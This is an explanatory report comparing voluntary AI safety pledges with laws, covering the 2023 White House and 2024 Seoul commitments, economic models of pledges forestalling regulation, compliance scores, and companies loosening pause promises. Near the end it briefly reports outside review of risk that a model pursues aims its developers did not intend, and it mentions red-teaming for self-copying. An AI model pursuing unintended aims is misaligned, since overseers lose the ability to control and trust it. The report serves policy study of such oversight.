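# Voluntary and legislated AI safety commitments, and how countries can adapt them without full harmonisation

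## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and how does it differ from a law?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company, not required by any law, about how it will test, secure or report on its AI systems. The companies that build the most powerful models have made many such promises since 2023, some on their own initiative and some at the request of governments. A law is passed by a legislature and binds every company within its scope, including those that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. Public authorities can punish companies that break it. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and some US states have passed laws that cover some of what the companies had already promised to do.

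Nearly all of these promises concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents). Under that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model within a year because newer models have surpassed it.

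Lawmakers often use a compute threshold to decide which models a rule covers, because they want a criterion they can measure. The rule applies to any model whose training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, exceeds the threshold. A legislature might choose 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before testing what the model can do. However, computation is only a proxy for capability, and a developer with better methods can build a more capable model with less computation.

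A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR traces the practice to September 2023 and counted twelve companies with such a document in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

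Harmonisation means giving several jurisdictions the same legal rules. The European Union does this for its member countries when it passes a regulation. Countries can also cooperate without harmonising, for instance by accepting each other's safety test results while keeping their own laws.

### Five instruments, from a company policy to a statute

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. The G7 group of rich democracies and Canada each have a "code of conduct" for AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classes both as voluntary. The EU's "code of practice", however, is tied to a binding law. It is more useful to ask who writes a document, who checks that companies follow it, who may change it, and what happens to companies that don't follow it.

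A company's own policy has the least force. The developer writes it, its staff check compliance, and management can change it at any time. A breach carries no specific penalty, though it may damage the company's reputation, and general laws against deception may apply if the company misled customers or investors. No regulator is responsible for detecting breaches.

When companies make a pledge to a government, officials announce a common text with the companies' names under it, so outsiders can judge several companies against the same wording. These pledges usually lack a way to check compliance. Wang and colleagues found that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the pledges it secured in 2023, or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The wording was also so loose that the researchers had to break it into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone.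 Pledges can be changed informally, as when the White House altered the scope of its own text between one round of signatures and the next. They can also outlast the government that asked for them. The companies' promises remained in place after the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Breaking a pledge brings no legal penalty, and the same is true of the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

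Under a testing agreement, a company gives a government body access to its models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in the United States in August 2024, each through a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes how the memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model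 can do.

A testing agreement may be no more legally binding than a pledge, but it gives a government agency real access to test the company's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding. The company and the agency agree on the terms and can renegotiate them. The two original agreements were renegotiated, and *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that they were continuing under updated memoranda. If the tests find a problem, the agency gives the company feedback, and NIST calls the changes that follow "voluntary product improvements".

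President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, extended this model without making it compulsory. Federal agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that crosses the benchmark's threshold, before selected "trusted partners" receive it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. As the law firm Alston & Bird stresses in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

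Outsiders know little about how this testing works. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A company could fail to meet such a framework without anyone outside government finding out.

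A code of practice tied to a law combines a voluntary commitment with a legal duty. The law sets the duty, and the code, which companies may choose to sign, describes a way to meet it. In the EU, independent experts drafted the code with comments from industry and others, and the regulator that enforces the law also oversees the code. Experts and officials can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. A company that refuses to sign the code, or signs and then departs from it, must show that it meets the legal duty some other way or face the law's penalties.

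A statute is the strongest of the five. Public officials enforce it, and only the legislature that writes it can amend it, though a court may strike it down. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). BillTrack50's summary of the bill lists civil penalties of up to $1 million. Companies had already been publishing similar frameworks for two years under voluntary commitments.

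### The White House commitments of July 2023

Two pledges to governments supplied much of the content that later codes and statutes took up. The earlier one came from the Biden White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, which made fifteen, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments:

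1. Test models internally and with outside experts by red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The tests are to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, the ability of a model to copy itself, and bias.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that the companies set up or join.
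3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only staff whose job requires it should have access, and the company should run a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Build watermarks or other markers that let people tell when audio or visual content comes from an AI system. Text is not included.
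6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, its limits, the uses it suits and the safety tests it went through.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The eight commitments vary widely in how much they require. The third names particular measures that an auditor could look for. The seventh commits companies "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which probably any company could claim to do. A company can keep the eighth by building products it already wanted to build. None of the eight sets a condition under which a company must hold a model back.

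The commitments may also cover fewer models than they seem to. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July 2023 text applied it only to generative models more powerful overall than any "currently released" model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. If "currently" means July 2023, the text covers nearly every major model since. If it means the time of each new release, the text covers only models that beat every rival, and a company in second place could release its best system without those commitments applying. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This brought in the best new models from companies behind the leader, though any company's smaller or cheaper new models could still be exempt.

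The companies also said they intended the promises to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary. Both sides wrote the pledge as a stopgap, but they did not settle whose regulations would count or who would decide that a new rule covered substantially the same issues. A company could argue that a Californian or European law had ended part of its promise, and nobody has the authority to rule on that argument.

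### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the second pledge on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Its sixteen signatories came from more countries than the White House group. They included the large American developers, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

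The signatories reaffirmed most of the White House list almost word for word. They added a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and a description of what that framework should achieve. The text groups this under three outcomes.

Under the first outcome, identifying and managing risk, each company promises to assess its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. These thresholds are levels of risk, unlike compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation. The company describes how it will keep risk below its thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. If it cannot keep the risk below them, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

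This last promise goes well beyond anything in the 2023 text, and the UK government put it near the top of its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). How much it binds a company depends on the risk threshold, which the company sets itself. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and should choose thresholds that make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. But a company that sets its threshold very high could keep the promise without ever holding back a model.

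The second outcome, accountability, mostly concerns internal management, such as assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the rest. The third is transparency. Companies promise to report publicly on their progress, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promise to share the withheld detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Finally, they will explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, which means a company can answer that no outsiders do.

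The signatories kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain what changed and why. This gives them more flexibility than a statute would, but it slightly discourages the quiet rewriting that a purely internal policy allows.

### From promises to law

Several people who welcomed the Seoul text expected law to follow. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said that it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. People have long disagreed about whether promises are a useful first step towards law or mainly delay it. A legislature that does act has to work out how to turn a promise into a legal duty, since companies can easily agree to phrases like "as appropriate"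 that are hard to enforce. Because the same companies sell the same models in many countries, governments also have to decide how far their laws can differ while still letting companies and regulators rely on shared standards.

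## Should industry commitments come before a law?

Many people who want voluntary commitments first also want binding rules eventually. Their dispute with those who want a law first is mostly about whether a period of commitments leads to a better law or makes any law less likely.

### The case for promises first

Companies can make voluntary commitments before a law is ready. California's SB 53 took effect two and a half years after the first companies signed the White House commitments. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that older laws also cover some of the harm in the meantime. He gives the example of a political consultant who used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in a primary. US regulators fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls.

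Wildeford's main argument is that if companies first try a practice voluntarily, a legislature can see whether it works before making it compulsory. Lawmakers find it hard to write good rules for dangers that nobody has studied well, and a bad rule can last for decades. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that the act's supporters would presumably welcome.

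Wildeford describes the move from voluntary commitments to law as a cycle. Individual companies write their own policies, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then set broad, nonbinding goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies work out how to meet the goals, and the practices that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow the best practice, or if it falls short, the legislature writes it into law, perhaps with requirements that no company volunteered for. He says aviation safety developed this way, with airlines' voluntary standards later forming the foundation of federal rules.

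Voluntary commitments are easier to revise than statutes, so a developer that discovers a new dangerous capability can add a test for it to its safety framework within days.

Industry commitments can also cross borders. No single legislature governs all the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so a common pledge was probably the only way to cover them all with one text in 2024.

### The case for a law first

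The most common objection to putting industry commitments first is that they can make a law less likely or delay it, which is called forestalling. Economists have studied this closely, and their models come later in this section.

Another objection is that a pledge binds only the companies that choose to sign it. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Developers would be better off if they all took care, but one that takes less care moves faster and spends less, which puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Partial membership matters less in some industries. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that has to meet a collective pollution target or face a tax, and found that some firms would still join even though others benefited without joining. That result doesn't carry over well to frontier AI, because firms that sign a pollution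 agreement can cut more to make up for those that don't, while one developer's careful testing doesn't make a rival's model safer.

Companies also have a lot of influence over what they promise, as with the risk thresholds in the Seoul text, and can later drop a promise that has become inconvenient. Google announced in 2018, after staff protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified. Legislators could also have changed a law, but only after a public debate.

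The cycle from goals to law also takes time, and aviation had decades to complete it. The cycle depends on people surviving their mistakes and learning from them. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. If an AI system could cause a global disaster, nobody could count on a second attempt. Wildeford therefore supports voluntary commitments as a starting point but expects governments to need stronger measures soon.

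The best reason to begin with voluntary commitments is that lawmakers can learn from them, but this reason weakens with time. Once several companies have published safety frameworks for two years, lawmakers learn much less from a third year of voluntary publication than they did from the first. The argument is stronger for practices that nobody yet knows how to do well.

### A model of an AI race with pledges

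*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes a more formal case for pledges. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well.

Two development teams race towards a large prize. In every round each team either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The teams share a small market income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish, after about 100 rounds of work at normal speed, wins 10,000, and teams that finish together split it. A team that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. The probability of that disaster decides what kind of race it is. Putting these values into the model's formulas gives each team's average payoff per round:

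| A team that is... | Disaster risk 0.2 | Disaster risk 0.6 | Disaster risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, against a safe rival | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| unsafe, against a safe rival | 122 | 61 | 15 |
| unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 62 | 31 | 8 |
| safe, against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 0.9, skipping precautions is a bad bet, and safe teams come to dominate without any rules. At 0.2, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so risk-taking counts as good for everyone in the model. Intermediate risks are harder. At 0.6, two safe teams earn 51 each and two unsafe teams only 31, but a team facing a safe rival can raise its payoff from 51 to 61 by skipping precautions, so both teams end up unsafe and earn less.

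A rule that punishes every unsafe team by slowing it down helps when risk is in the middle range, if the sanction is strong enough. When risk is low, however, a sanction that is effective and easy to impose also stops risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but early in a technology's life nobody knows the risk well enough to do that.

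Han and colleagues therefore let teams sign an agreement to be safe, which takes effect only if both sign. The choice creates five strategies:

- A team can sign, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it.
- It can sign and keep the agreement but leave the punishing to others.
- It can sign and then cheat.
- It can refuse to sign and openly skip precautions.
- It can refuse to sign and take precautions anyway.

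A team that signs in good faith stops taking precautions if its rival refuses to sign. Only a team that signs and then breaks its commitment faces punishment, either from its rival, which gives up some of its own speed to slow the cheat down, or from an outside institution such as the European Union.

The table shows why this works. When the risk is 0.6, a team that refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival instead of a safe one it can exploit. It earns 31, while two signers who keep their word earn 51 each, so signing spreads. When the risk is 0.2, two teams that refuse earn 62 each against the signers' 51, so refusing spreads and nobody is punished for it. Neither outcome requires a regulator to know the risk. In the simulations, pledges backed by sanctions avoided the over-regulation at low risk, and in the middle range they led to less unsafe behaviour than sanctions on all risk-taking did.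 They left the good outcome at high risk unchanged. Outside institutions punished about as effectively as partners did. Cheats survived when punishing them slowed the partner as much as it slowed the cheat.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. At a risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones, so expected harm to outsiders above that amount would reverse the model's conclusion about low-risk races. The model also assumes that teams can tell who has signed and who has cheated, and that signers punish a rival that refuses to sign by dropping their own precautions, which few people would want real AI developers to do.

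The pledges in the model also carry penalties, unlike the White House and Seoul pledges. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce the pledges. Their model supports enforceable agreements that companies are free to refuse, which are quite different from what companies have signed so far.

### How a promise can forestall a law

Experiments suggest that voluntary commitments can forestall a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for strict government rules among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so a pledge that looks successful because many companies have joined may also be the most likely to forestall a law.

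A firm can gain from making a voluntary pledge if the pledge makes a costly law less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a proposed law would cost a firm 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the firm's expected cost is 60. If a pledge costs 30 and lowers the chance of the law to 20%, the firm's expected cost falls to 50, which is 30 for the pledge plus 20 for the law. The firm therefore makes the pledge.

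Suppose the law would be worth 300 to the public and the pledge 90, and that the law replaces the pledge if it passes. Suppose also that the pledge lowers the law's chance of passing from 60% to 20%. Without the pledge, the public's expected benefit is 0.6 × 300, or 180. With it, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 300 plus 0.8 × 90, or 132. The firm gains 10 and the public loses 48. If the pledge is worth 200 instead, the public's expected benefit rises to 220. The break-even value is 150, so with these probabilities a pledge has to deliver at least half of what the law would. How much a real pledge delivers depends heavily on whether companies keep it.

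If the law had only a 0.2 chance of passing without the pledge and a 0.1 chance with it, pledging would cost the firm 40 in expectation, against 20 for doing nothing, so the firm wouldn't pledge. It would only make a pledge that cost less than 10. A weak threat of law therefore tends to produce either no pledges or very cheap ones.

The example takes the fall in probability as given, but in real politics people decide how hard to push for a law. Economists who have modelled that decision disagree about whether the public gains.

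Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, considered a regulator and a polluting firm negotiating an agreement that would take the place of a possible law. With a single firm, they found that a deal that benefits both sides always exists. Suppose the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing, and the firm offers to do 60 per cent of what it would require, with certainty. Firms usually start with the cheapest measures, and the first measures usually do the most good, so the offer costs the firm less than the law's expected cost and gives the public more than its expected benefit. A more probable law generally makes the firm agree to do more, and a probable enough law can bring the agreement up to the best level for society, though not always. With several firms, free-riding can prevent a deal.

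Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000) removes the negotiation. Firms act first, then citizens decide whether to pay for a political campaign for stricter rules, which firms lobby against. A pledge can forestall a law because campaigning is expensive. Suppose that in the example above a campaign costs the public 130 and gives the law its 0.6 chance. Without a pledge, campaigning yields 180 less 130, or 50, so citizens campaign. With a pledge worth 90, campaigning yields 86 after costs, because citizens would still have the pledge if the law failed. Not campaigning yields 90, so they accept the pledge. They end up with 90 rather than 50, and the firm pays 30 rather than an expected 60. Both sides are better off, although the public has less protection, on average, than a campaign would have brought.

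Maxwell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If forestalling happens, both firms and citizens gain compared with a political fight in which the firms had done nothing voluntarily. The proof assumes that neither side's lobbying does much to change how effective the other's is. The example shows what can go wrong when a pledge weakens the campaign. If the campaign costs 60, it would yield 120 without a pledge. If the pledge cuts the campaign's chance of success to 0.2, campaigning yields only 72, so citizens settle for the pledge at 90 and end up worse off than if the firm had made no pledge.

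Maxwell and colleagues' result is also less comforting than Segerson and Miceli's. Because consumers far outnumber firms, they find it harder to act together, so a political fight produces less protection than would be ideal for society. Voluntary action can leave protection even further from that ideal, although everyone saves on campaigning. Segerson and Miceli's analysis suggests that governments should strengthen the threat of law, but Maxwell and colleagues warn that if campaigning becomes too cheap, firms may decide that a law is inevitable and stop volunteering anything.

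Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what the regulator can do. In their model, the regulator works to get a law passed until further effort is no longer worthwhile. The more a firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator tries less hard and the law becomes less likely. If legislation is the regulator's only tool, the public still gains from the firm's early action, because the regulator reduces its effort only as far as the firm's improvement justifies. But if the regulator can also negotiate an agreement, the public loses. The firm agrees to a deal only because it fears the law, and its early action has made the law less of a threat, so it can hold out for a weaker deal.

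That distinction matters for AI, where the US government has negotiated pledges and testing agreements while Congress has considered laws. It also affects the worked example, because a careful regulator wouldn't let the chance of a law fall from 0.6 to 0.2 in exchange for a pledge worth less than a third as much as the law. The chance would probably fall that far only if voters or officials overrated the pledge. The experiments on environmental programmes show that modest promises reduce the demand for rules, though some of that reduction could be a sensible response to a smaller problem.

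### How strong does the threat of law need to be?

*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a literature review, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat of regulation. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) found a less simple relationship. In their model, an advocacy group pays a fixed cost to campaign for a law, and the industry can do just enough voluntarily that the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The table below uses their formulas and assumes that the campaign costs the group a tenth of what it would gain from the law. Costs in the table are percentages of the industry's cost of complying with the law.

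| Chance that the law passes | Share of the law's demands the industry must volunteer | Cost of volunteering | Expected cost of facing the law | Does the industry volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 15% | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | No |
| 80% | 87.5% | 77% | 80% | Yes |

If a law has a 15 per cent chance of passing, the industry can keep campaigners from pushing for it with small commitments. At 80 per cent, it volunteers most of what the law would require, since it would very likely have to do it anyway. In between, the industry does better to risk a law than to promise enough to keep campaigners away. A wave of voluntary promises may therefore mean that companies expect a law, or that they are trying to prevent an unlikely one with small concessions. Judging which applies to an AI pledge requires looking at how much it demands.

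All of this assumes that companies keep their promises. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops that assumption. In its model, agreements have no legal force, and the only punishment for breaking one is that the regulator goes back to the legislature and asks for a law. Because that punishment comes later, a company that cares little about the future may sign to gain time, with no intention of complying. Such agreements never reach the best level of protection for society, although they are sometimes better than the law that a heavily lobbied legislature would pass. Hansen (1997) found that a regulator may also accept an agreement that leaves society worse off, and that an effective legislative veto reduces this risk without removing it.

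AI companies fit Glachant's impatient signatory fairly well. A few months' lead may be worth a great deal to them, so a law that arrives two years after they break a pledge is a weak punishment, and they may find a pledge worth signing just to delay a law by two years.

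## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have only partly kept their voluntary commitments. The leading developers have published evidence that they do most of what they promised the White House in 2023, but most of the other signatories have published much less. Four leading developers have also loosened their promises to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. How well companies keep their pledges affects how much the public gains or loses when a pledge prevents a law from being passed.

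### Scoring the White House commitments

The fullest study of compliance covers the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues rated all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, producing 480 scores. They counted only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

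The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points, or 13%, two of which every other company also earned. But Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than fifteen months before it. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Anthropic was the only company that disclosed a programme to detect insider threats.

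A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had kept its promise, but the company may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company may guard its weights well but not publish how, because a detailed description could help a thief. Eight companies also scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Those zeros probably do reflect inaction, because a bounty works only if people know about it.

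The scoring can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The average for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. Companies that largely don't develop models got no similar allowance on weight security and scored zero. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall to about 47%.

Some commitments were worded so vaguely that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

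Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If a company was testing its models and publishing reports on them before it signed, its high score is little evidence that the pledge changed anything. The researchers didn't score companies before they signed, so they can't separate the pledge's effect from what companies were already doing.

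The indicator for sharing information with government does capture something new. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point, through testing memoranda they signed a year after the pledge. The pledge may not be why they signed them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment. Such a report would be more useful if companies also identified which of those practices were new.

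### Safety frameworks and later ratings

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by early 2025 is easy to check. Twenty companies had made this promise by February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks that year, so if its count was complete, at least eight signatories had not published one.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai) had both made the Seoul promise, so by the institute's account each had missed the deadline by more than a year. These breaches are clearer than most breaches of voluntary commitments because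 the promise had a date and required a public document.

The index covers more than compliance. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the index's results beside the White House scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3 for the index, where 2.0 is a C.

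| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall safety score, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | did not sign | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | 0.87 | D- |
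| xAI | did not sign | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | 0.33 | F |

The index and Wang and colleagues measured different things, so the index's lower marks don't mean that the leading companies got worse after 2024. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence for each thing it promised, while the institute's experts judged whether its practices were good enough, which is a much harder test. The experts also graded companies on matters that none had made promises about, including whether they had endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Mistral's last place is therefore only partly evidence of broken promises.

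The institute assessed safety frameworks using indicators developed by SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these documents and last updated them in July 2026. The indicators cover how a company looks for risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it applies and who has the authority to decide. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring and judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They found that thresholds across the industry are rarely numerical, so the public can't tell which test result should trigger stronger safeguards. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and found no clear decision-making authority at Google DeepMind or xAI. Vague thresholds make compliance look better than it is, because outsiders can rarely prove that a company has crossed them.

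The reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some outside testers receive money from the developers. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other developer disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume their official statements are true. It did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they seldom disclose this. In 2026, weight security is therefore as hard for outsiders to judge as it was when Wang and colleagues scored it.

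### Rewriting the promise to pause

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as a model neared a danger threshold.

Anthropic's case has drawn the most debate. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to a unilateral pause. Version 3.0, which replaced version 2.2 in early 2026, commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. It adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety work, and lets senior executives, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company veto major advances in capability.

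The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He objects that Anthropic can change it at any time, and that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei was replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed the revision among a series of retreats. He argues more broadly that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that it has far more influence at the frontier.

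He also pointed to costly decisions that Anthropic had made. For example, it had its Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. If that account is right, Anthropic held back a valuable product for months despite having loosened its written promise to pause, which shows that a company can behave better than its framework requires.

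The other developers made similar changes. One reviewer for the index noted that OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. In the reviewers' judgement, Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also backslid. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI, so Google's abandoned weapons pledge was part of a wider shift.

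There is a reasonable case for making a pause conditional. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a developer that pauses alone may prevent little harm and lose its lead. But if every developer's duty depends on what the others do, no company has to move first. In the model by Han and colleagues, conditional promises can still work if companies can see who has signed and someone punishes those who cheat. Current proposals mostly lack these safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The institute points out that they did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

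It is hard to settle whether these revisions broke the Seoul commitments. Signatories may revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, but a promise to consider halting looks weaker than the Seoul promise to halt. No authority exists to rule on this.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Ratings based on public documents can't detect failures that a company doesn't publish. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site rud.is, describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous material. The disclosure came in the second of its new risk reports, published on 14 August. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, which concerned chemical and biological weapons, and its written policy could have looked sound the whole time.

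Outsiders have examined Anthropic more closely than most companies, because METR has reviewed parts of both its risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research as very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support that rating.

The next review, in October, dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers changed some wording after its feedback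 but none of their conclusions.

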